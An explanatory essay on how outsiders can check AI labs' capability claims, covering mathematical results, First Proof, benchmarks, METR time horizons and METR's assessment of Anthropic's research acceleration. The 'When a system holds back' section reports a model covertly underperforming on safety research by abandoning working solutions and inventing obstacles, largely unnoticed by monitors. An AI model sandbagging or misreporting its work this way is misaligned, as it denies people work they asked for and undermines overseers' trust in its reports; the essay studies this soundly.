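When a laboratory announces a proof or a discovery, it usually wants readers to conclude that its system can do other work of the same kind. A correct result doesn't establish that by itself, even if several kernels have accepted it. A checker also needs to know whether the answer was new, how many other problems the system failed to solve, how much people helped and what the work cost. Terence Tao's lecture *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) conjectures that AI tools will soon accomplish some research-level tasks "at some expense", with "some level of human supervision" and "some non-trivial success rate", without specifying the amounts. Two laboratories could announce the same theorem but differ greatly in expense, supervision and success rate.

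A benchmark score shows more about a system's capability than a single correct result does, because everyone can see how many questions the benchmark contains. But the questions may have leaked, the answer key may be wrong, and an average can hide how often a system fails on easy tasks.

### Was the answer new?

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that tracks these problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site listed the problems as open because he knew of no solutions, and GPT-5 had found published papers that solved them. Weil deleted the post.

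The solutions were correct, so checking the mathematics would not have exposed the mistake. GPT-5 had shown that it could search the literature well, which is useful because old or obscure papers are hard to find. But searching the literature is a different ability from proving a theorem.

AI systems have since solved Erdős problems that really were open, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) counts these solutions among AI's greatest successes in mathematics. But novelty is often a matter of degree. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a system may reproduce a published solution or combine known techniques in a way that counts as legitimate research. It can be hard to judge where a given proof falls between the two.

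In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's models on ordinary conjectures instead of famous ones. They randomly picked 200 recent mathematics papers, took one conjecture from each, and gave the models up to three attempts at it. The models proposed counterexamples to 70 of the conjectures and proofs of 55. A fresh copy of the same model approved 84% of these answers, but no expert checked them, and Jenne and colleagues warn against treating the figures as rates of newly solved problems.

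Even the answers that passed this review varied a lot in what they contributed. Later papers had already settled nine of the conjectures that the models proved, and the models gave an independent argument for only three of those nine. The AI reviewer classified about 60% of the counterexamples from the first two attempts as "off-the-shelf", meaning that a specialist would routinely try them. Some counterexamples relied on careless wording. For example, the trivial group, which has a single element, disproved a number theory conjecture that was probably meant to exclude it.

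An "open" conjecture may be one that nobody has seriously tried to prove. Mathematicians sometimes end a paper with a conjecture that they expect someone to settle soon. Settling such a conjecture is weaker evidence of ability than solving a problem that many experts have failed to solve.

### How many problems did the system try?

Suppose a laboratory announces that its system has solved 20 open problems. The system's success rate is 80% if it tried 25 problems, but 1% if it tried 2,000. Someone with another problem of the same kind should expect a solution in the first case and a failure in the second. The 20 proofs could be identical in both cases, so nobody can learn the success rate by reading them.

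Checking errors also matter more when a system makes many attempts. Suppose referees wrongly accept 1% of faulty proofs. They would probably accept none of 25 faulty proofs, but they would accept about 20 of 2,000, even if the system had produced no correct ones. A proof assistant greatly reduces this problem if people have checked the formal statements.

The same issue arises when a system makes many attempts at a single problem. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one correct proof (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). That ability is valuable if Lean can pick out the correct proof automatically, but much less so if a mathematician has to read all 300.

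The remedy is to fix the list of problems in advance and report every failure. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 open problems on his website for their interest and difficulty, and he and Adamczewski gave five AI systems $300 to spend on each problem. The systems had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

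The total number of problems is also known for OpenAI's October 2026 release, which has 372 results from about 4,000 problems, or 9%. Leech and colleagues contrast this with a 45% success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The problems and budgets were different, so these rates don't show that either system is better. But each rate is more informative than a list of successes alone.

### Human help and cost

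A mathematician can help an AI system by suggesting an approach, rejecting dead ends or noticing which of many drafts looks promising. After months of such guidance, a correct proof is evidence of what the mathematician and the system can do together, but not of what the system would have done alone or with a less expert user. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of the direction for the Riemann proof came from Alpöge, so outside checkers can't tell how much the system would have done alone.

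A result from a single prompt is much better evidence about the system. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, one agent working from one prompt produced almost all of the October results. A prompt can still give away part of the answer. For example, asking a system to disprove a conjecture suggests that the conjecture is false. The best check is for an outsider to give the same prompt to the same model, but this is impossible while the model is unreleased.

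The cost determines who can use the ability and how often. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the computing for each October result cost $100 to $1,000. In the study by Jenne and colleagues, a conjecture that went through all three attempts typically cost about $3. Such figures understate the cost of a success if they leave out the failures. At $500 an attempt and one success in ten, each solved problem costs $5,000 on average, and someone must also spend time identifying which attempt succeeded.

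### First Proof: unpublished problems and sealed answers

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians tried to address several of these difficulties at once by publishing ten problems from their own research (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, *First Proof*, 2026). They had solved each problem with a proof of about five pages or less and had never posted the answers online or mentioned them in a talk. They put encrypted answers on a website, invited anyone to try the problems with AI, and released the answers about a week later.

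No system could look up a solution, because none had been published. Everyone knew there were ten problems, so nobody could quietly drop the hard ones. The mathematicians sealed their answers in advance, which committed them to having solutions, and the deadline limited how long people could spend helping their systems.

OpenAI's model appeared to solve five of the problems and Google's Aletheia system six, although experts disagreed about one of the six, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Together they solved as many as eight, at least partially. The best public models had solved only two in the organisers' earlier tests, and outside groups that combined several models solved just one more during the week.

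The companies may have done better because they had stronger unreleased models or better software around them. They may also have had more human help, which the organisers had no way to check. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes OpenAI as saying that its staff "sometimes suggested retrying strategies that appeared fruitful in earlier attempts", and notes that the rules forbade such help. Google said that no one had intervened in its system's work, but outsiders could not verify this.

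Grading was difficult too. The organisers had not set up a formal process, so mathematicians discussed the solutions online and reached an informal consensus. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Some mistakes were hard to find, such as an error in a tedious calculation or a published theorem quoted in a stronger form than the original.

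*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers ran every system themselves in the second round. They gave each system ten new problems and up to 24 hours, with no human input after the start, and recorded the logs and costs. They then replaced the systems' names with animal names and recruited 30 specialists to grade the solutions, with two or three reading each solution. A solution passed if the editors, after reading the specialists' reports, judged it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions.

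The four systems that took part were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call one or more models many times to plan, attempt and check a solution. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed on five for a total of $117. ProofCouncil, a harness from a team based mainly at ETH Zürich, passed on six for $3,186, about 27 times as much. It submitted nothing for another problem because of a technical fault, and might otherwise have passed on that one too.

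The referees' reports are much more informative than the totals. On one geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem from a real paper that contained no such theorem, then easily deduced the required result from it. On another problem, three systems produced correct proofs by adapting a published argument, and two of the systems even copied its labels without citing it. But ProofCouncil solved a probability problem that had taken the three people who contributed it four to five weeks. Its proof used a different approach from theirs and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result.

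The systems had improved by the third round, in October 2026. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten new problems for $36 in total, while ProofCouncil, now using newer models, solved nine for $1,888. Between them, the systems solved all ten. A system based on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none and cost about $2,000. Graders could now give wrong answers negative scores, so a system did better by leaving a problem blank than by submitting a faulty proof.

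| Round | Who ran the systems | How people graded the answers | Best score | Cost of the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | The participants | Informal online discussion | 6 of 10, one disputed (Google's Aletheia) | Unknown |
| May–June 2026 | First Proof | 30 referees who did not know which system wrote what | 6 of 10 (ProofCouncil) | $3,186 |
| October 2026 | First Proof | 30 referees, with negative scores for wrong answers | 9 of 10 (ProofCouncil) | $1,888 |

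The later rounds are far better evidence for a capability claim than a laboratory's announcement, but ten problems are a small sample. If a system has a fixed chance of solving problems of this kind, a score of nine out of ten is consistent with a chance anywhere from about 56% to more than 99%. The problems are also harder than a random selection from mathematicians' notes. Before the second round, the organisers tested candidate problems on several current models, discarded two whose answers turned out to follow from published work, and kept ten that the models had not solved.

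First Proof also cannot confirm claims about models that the public cannot use. For the second round, its organisers turned down offers to test the most advanced internal models, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. This made the tests repeatable, but it excluded systems like the one behind OpenAI's October papers.

First Proof measures only the last stage of research, when someone has already worked out exactly what to prove. Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete way to test whether a system can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

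### Leaked questions and who controls the hidden ones

Most benchmarks have far more questions than First Proof and use a program to grade the answers. Their main weakness is contamination, which means that the model was trained on the questions or answers. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's questions by reasoning but has memorised the answers to 30% of them. If the memorised questions are no easier than the rest, it will score 72% (all of the 30%, plus 60% of the other 70%), and a checker who sees only the score can't tell that it is inflated.

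Benchmark developers therefore keep some or all questions private. FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, has 338 difficult mathematics problems, of which only 12 are public. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI, whose models are tested on the benchmark, funded it and has exclusive access to a subset of the problems.

A company with access to the questions could train a model on them or use them to choose which version to release. OpenAI's access is not evidence that it did either, but an outsider comparing its models with a competitor's should prefer results on questions that neither company has seen.

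Even an unleaked test becomes less private with each use, because the tester usually has to send the questions to the company's computers. When Abouzaid and colleagues tested their first set of problems, they turned off the option to share data for training, but Google still kept the conversations for three days and OpenAI for 30. In the second round, they arranged for the companies to retain nothing from the preliminary tests. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was not available on those terms, so they did not use it until the real test.

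Independent testers may get a different score from the developer's. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath. When Epoch AI tested the version OpenAI released the following April, it scored about 10%. Both figures could have been right, because the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI may have allowed more computation, and the set of questions had changed.

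A score reflects both the model and the settings, tools and budget used in the test. A laboratory's own score may show what the model can do under the best conditions, which is relevant to judging its risks. When outsiders repeat the test, their result is better evidence of what customers will get.

### When the answer key is wrong

Another disadvantage of private questions is that few people can check them for mistakes. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%.

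Errors in an answer key can hide progress. If a third of the answers in a key were wrong, a system that solved every problem correctly would score only about 67%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had seen the key, because it would otherwise be very unlikely to give so many of the same wrong answers.

Theoretical physicists found a similar problem on a smaller scale. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists. A world expert in the right area could solve a typical problem in about a day or less without AI. Each answer was a hard-to-guess number or list of numbers, so a program could grade it without interpreting a formula.

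GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run programs, answered 49 of the 50 problems correctly at an average cost of $2.33. Chandra and colleagues had initially marked several of the 49 wrong, but when they asked the experts who had contributed those problems to look again, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. Once the experts had fixed these errors, Astra's answer was right in every case.

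This is a striking result, but this way of finding errors can miss some. Experts have a reason to recheck a solution when a strong system disagrees with it, but they are unlikely to do so when the system's answer matches the key, even if both are wrong. Some contributors had also used AI to help solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely. A fairer procedure would also recheck a random sample of the matching answers.

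Chandra and colleagues ran each system only once under each set of conditions, so small differences between scores mean little. For example, the model GLM 5.3 solved 21 problems with web search and 26 without it. The lower score came mainly from a sign error that the model made early in a set of linked problems and carried through the rest, not from web access making it worse at physics.

Astra's score shows that it can carry out well-defined calculations across many areas of physics, more than any one physicist could cover. The problems extend known methods, and people had already decided what was worth calculating. The researchers say that, in their experience, current systems are poor at choosing interesting problems or switching to a more manageable one when stuck, but they acknowledge that they have not measured this.

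### How often does it fail?

A high average can also hide errors on questions that almost anyone could answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, is a benchmark of 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so a tester can see whether a system still answers correctly when the question changes slightly.

The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right every time, across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 86%. The gap was much larger for weaker models. Each of 12 representative models scored at least 98.5% when one success in four tries was enough, but their scores ranged from 92.4% down to 18.6% when all four tries had to succeed.

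Some scores measure whether a system succeeds at least once in several attempts, and others measure whether it succeeds every time. Which score matters depends on how the system is used. A mathematician who can check every proof may need only one correct proof in four attempts. A company that uses an AI system to process payments needs it to be right every time, and may not notice when it is wrong.

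Comparing how often a system answers a question correctly once with how often it does so several times in a row shows whether its errors are predictable. Suppose two systems both answer 97% of questions correctly. The first always fails on the same 3%, so it will answer 97% of the questions correctly four times in a row. The second makes its errors at random, so it will do this for only about 89% of them (0.97⁴). People can learn to avoid the first system's weak spots, but they have to check everything the second one does. In a job with 100 steps, each with a 3% chance of a random error, the second system would finish without a mistake only about 5% of the time.

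Kelly and colleagues built the benchmark from questions that some model had already answered wrongly, and they looked for failures that people would find surprising. Models are therefore likely to have higher error rates on it than on a random selection of easy questions.

### Time horizons

A percentage score is hard to interpret unless people know how difficult the questions were. In 2025 METR introduced a measure called the time horizon, which expresses a task's difficulty as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. An AI system's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%.

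METR first pays people with the right skills to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. This is called baselining. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve to the successes and failures. The curve has the form

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

where p is the probability that the system succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1, so p is one half. The number β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

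A system with a horizon of eight hours and β equal to 1 has a 50% chance of success on an eight-hour task, 80% on a two-hour task and 20% on a 32-hour task. It reaches 99% reliability only on tasks that a person could finish in about five minutes, so its horizon depends on how often its user can accept failure.

An eight-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the system may finish them in minutes. It doesn't show that the system can replace a person for a working day, because the tasks have clear instructions and usually an automatic test of success. METR asked software maintainers to review AI-written code and found that they would reject about half of the changes that pass such tests.

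The measure works best when a system succeeds on many of the tasks and fails on many others. Once it completes nearly all of them, the data no longer show the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. In February 2026, METR first estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours, and warned that the model was close to exhausting METR's set of tasks.

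Longer tasks would solve this, but someone has to time people doing them to set a baseline. If METR wanted 20 tasks that each take a person a month, or about 160 hours, and hired three people for each, it would need 9,600 hours of skilled work, or nearly five person-years. At $100 an hour, that would cost $960,000, and any result would take at least a month. Some people would also give up or fail, leaving no completion time. By the time the baselines were ready, the laboratories might have released several better models.

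Testers could ask experts to estimate how long a task would take instead of timing them. This is much cheaper, but people are often wrong about how long their own projects will take, and the horizon would depend on those guesses. Testers could also use tasks whose difficulty is clear for other reasons, such as open problems in mathematics. Solving one shows that a system can do something new, but nobody knows how many hours to assign to a problem that no person has solved.

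### When a system holds back

All of these measures depend on the system trying. Models have become better at recognising when they are being tested. A model that recognises a test might work harder than usual, which would make its score overstate what users get, or less hard, which would make its score understate what it can do.

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes an example of the second kind. OpenAI staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. To measure the effect, they gave the model matched coding tasks, describing some as research to make AI safer and others as research to make it more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety group and about 16% in the capability group, and it didn't say that it was doing worse work on the safety tasks. An earlier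 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

Because the tasks were matched, a lack of skill can't easily explain the difference. Someone who saw only the safety tasks would have underestimated by more than a third how much of this work the model could complete. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work but did not find the exact cause. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour.

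Outsiders could use the same method on any model they can access, by changing the stated purpose of a task while keeping the work the same. They would find a gap in scores only if they happened to choose descriptions that the model treated differently. If the model held back equally under both, the scores would match and both would understate its capability.

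## Can outsiders confirm how fast a laboratory's AI is improving?

A test score describes one system at one time. Checking a claim about pace, such as a laboratory's statement that its research has doubled in speed, requires dated scores for several systems and an earlier rate to compare with. Outsiders can collect these for released models, but a laboratory's newest models are often unreleased, and only the laboratory has the records that could explain a change in pace.

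METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed outside check so far.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had a small team inside Anthropic, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, staff numbers, AI use and the computing power used to train models. Anthropic also showed them its estimates of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR relied on Anthropic's scores, and neither asked to try the unreleased models nor was given them.

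METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Not everyone on the team agreed, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The public evidence is a capability index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI publishes one, and Anthropic has its own version, called AECI.

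| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, including evidence it could not publish | About 2 times |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

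### From test scores to a rate

Capability indexes borrow a method called item response theory from educational testing. It gives each AI system an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and the expected score depends on the gap between them. In a simple version,

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − d))

where p is the share of questions the system gets right, a is its ability and d is the difficulty. A system scores 50% when a equals d, 73% when it is one unit higher, 88% at two units and 95% at three. Because systems and benchmarks share one scale, a system can get a score without taking every test, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains.

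To estimate the pace of improvement, an analyst plots each model's score against its date, fits one line to the models before October 2025 and another to those after it, and divides the second slope by the first. If scores had been rising by 14 points a year and then rose by 26.6 points a year, the ratio would be 1.9.

The method becomes less reliable as models approach perfect scores. In the formula above, improving from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 units of ability, but improving from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. A few wrong entries in an answer key can therefore greatly change a strong model's estimated ability. METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that its models get nearly everything right. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a later METR report on public models, found that the abilities relevant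 to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

The shape of the curve is also an assumption. The same test results can put models closer together or further apart on the scale, depending on how the analyst thinks difficulty varies among tasks. According to Brinsa, changing this assumption moved METR's estimate between 1.1 and 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 leaves this uncertainty out, because it covers only the error in each model's score. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI has since changed its index to give better-justified error estimates, but more accurate scores would not settle which models belong in the comparison.

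### The starting date and the unreleased models

Three of Anthropic's older models show how much the choice of dates can matter. The company released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, an upgrade in October that is often called 3.6, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), oaoage's Japanese-language summary of figures from Anthropic, lists their AECI scores as 130, 133 and 140. The scores rose by three points in the first four months and seven in the next four. Anyone who split this record in October 2024 would find that progress was 2.3 times as fast afterwards.

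METR had more models to work with, but its result has the same weakness. If Anthropic was unusually slow before October 2025, a return to normal would look like an acceleration. METR listed this among the reasons its estimate might be too high. One safeguard is to use software to choose the date. In one of its analyses, Epoch AI used a statistical rule that adds a change of slope only if it improves the fit enough to justify the extra complexity.

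When employees get a model before the public does, the measured rate of improvement depends on which date is used. If employees get a model six months after its predecessor, the public gets it six months after that, and it scores ten points higher, the index rises by 20 points a year using the employee date and 10 using the public date. METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones because Anthropic told it when each had become available to most employees.

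Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the old rate of progress before and after it, could explain the scores of the public models alone. The unreleased internal models don't fit that explanation, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. So the best evidence for distinguishing a lasting acceleration from a single jump comes from models that outsiders could not test. If Anthropic releases them, other evaluators can check their scores.

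### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%. If the pace had exactly doubled, an 80% share would mean that Anthropic would be improving at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it thought other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one employee said hiring was probably the biggest. Another said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more of them. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. METR also reported that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers had seen early signs of this.

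The 80% figure is hard to judge because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR writes that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress (getting better models from the same computing power) and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A reader would need this material to separate AI's contribution from that of new staff or a lucky idea.

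Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could help other laboratories go faster. He may well be right, since competitors would want a method that doubled one company's pace. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Publishing it would have let people who disagree with METR make their case, but it would not have settled the argument.

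### METR's reviews of the risk reports

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

METR objected mainly to a survey of employees who used the model, criticising its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. The argument as a whole did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

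The August report concerned a harder case. Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), to meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. In the public version of the report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its work considerably but had not yet doubled its pace.

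The private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that an overall figure above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

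The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless when the uncertainty runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The public wording was not false, but it hid how close the estimate was to 2. The choice of baseline also matters, because the threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, whereas METR's November estimate compares recent progress with a fixed period. Cotra, who works at METR but neither took part in the assessment nor saw the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

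### Why staff estimates mislead

In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October 2026. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR trial that ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source programmers worked on their own projects, and METR randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. Afterwards the programmers believed that AI had saved them about 20% of their time, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

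METR began a larger trial that August, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that tasks now took the original group 18% less time with AI and the new group 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20 hours. One participant finished none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. The trial therefore missed the cases where AI probably helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made this problem worse. In addition, programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

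The true saving was probably larger than the trial found, but nobody can say by how much. The models have also improved since then, so the 2025 result is much better evidence against trusting people's impressions than against the usefulness of current tools.

Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. Respondents to a METR survey in May 2026 reported that AI made them three times as fast, at the median, but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 (METR (2026)). Someone who quickly finishes a task that was hardly worth doing gains speed but adds little value. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applies a stricter definition to an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Under this definition, AI would have to help Anthropic as much as if its technical staff, working without AI, did everything four times as fast, including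 meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered that very unlikely.

A twelvefold gain for researchers and a twofold gain in progress could both be real. Cotra points out that models improve through both better methods and more training compute. Suppose each used to account for half of progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If their labour and the experiments matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of labour, so tripling that progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

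This is close to what the employees reported, but the agreement depends on how much weight labour is given relative to experiments. If labour had a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling progress on methods would take only about five times as much labour (3^(1/0.7) ≈ 4.8). Cotra describes her figure as very uncertain.

### Lines of code

Laboratories often cite how much code they produce because they can count it exactly. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic reported that its employees merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of it. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

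Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what the figure implies. He assumed that the new code was as good per line as the older code and no wordier. Under every economic model he tried, he found that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree. His argument depends on the assumption about quality, which Anthropic questions in its caveat.

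### Pretraining loss

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss, a measure that needs no exam questions. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the text that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 60% would have a loss of 0.51.

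Pachocki published the trend in the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. He suggested that laboratories adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's own curve and explains why loss alone would be a poor limit.

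His main objection is that loss does not register anything a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve problems and write code. oaoage reproduces the figures he used:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are 15.5 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. The three Claude Sonnet models whose scores rise from 130 to 140 also have nearly equal losses.

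A laboratory can also change its loss by adjusting how it trains the model or formats the test text. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their levels. An evaluator inside a laboratory could solve part of this problem by choosing the text and running the measurement. A limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous.

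Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that each laboratory publish how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this check partway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion.

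### The terms evaluators work on

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would have employee-like access. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six METR staff | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire; Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks |
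| Access | Company equipment, workspace and internal tools | An agreed scope, in a secure environment on site |
| Company's control | Can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report | Can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Right to publish | METR publishes its results | Each assessor publishes independently |

Both companies let evaluators disclose some of the limits on their work. METR could state whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's similar right to publicly explain the conditions of its work at OpenAI. The right to disclose such limits is valuable because, without it, a reader of the November assessment might have taken the index to be METR's main evidence.

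OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-level access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge. OpenAI asked the four organisations to assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring, not how fast its models are improving.

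Anthropic's stated criteria for an independent evaluator include holding no equity in the company and not depending on it. METR took no payment for the November assessment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens (units of AI use), which METR mostly used to analyse data. But an evaluator of unreleased models always depends on the company for access, and METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect whether companies give it access again. It also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

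### Could a company game the process?

Access of this kind is arguably the best check available. It let METR include unreleased models, compare the private August report with the public one, and rule out faster growth in training compute. METR could not have done this by testing only released models.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR warned that such a review would not withstand a developer who was trying to game it. In that more limited exercise, Anthropic wrote the argument and METR criticised it. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions in 2026, a real improvement, but Anthropic still supplied the scores and could decline individual requests. A company could make its progress look slower by delaying most employees' access to a new model, which would move the model's date, or make it look faster by training its models on tasks resembling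 the benchmarks.

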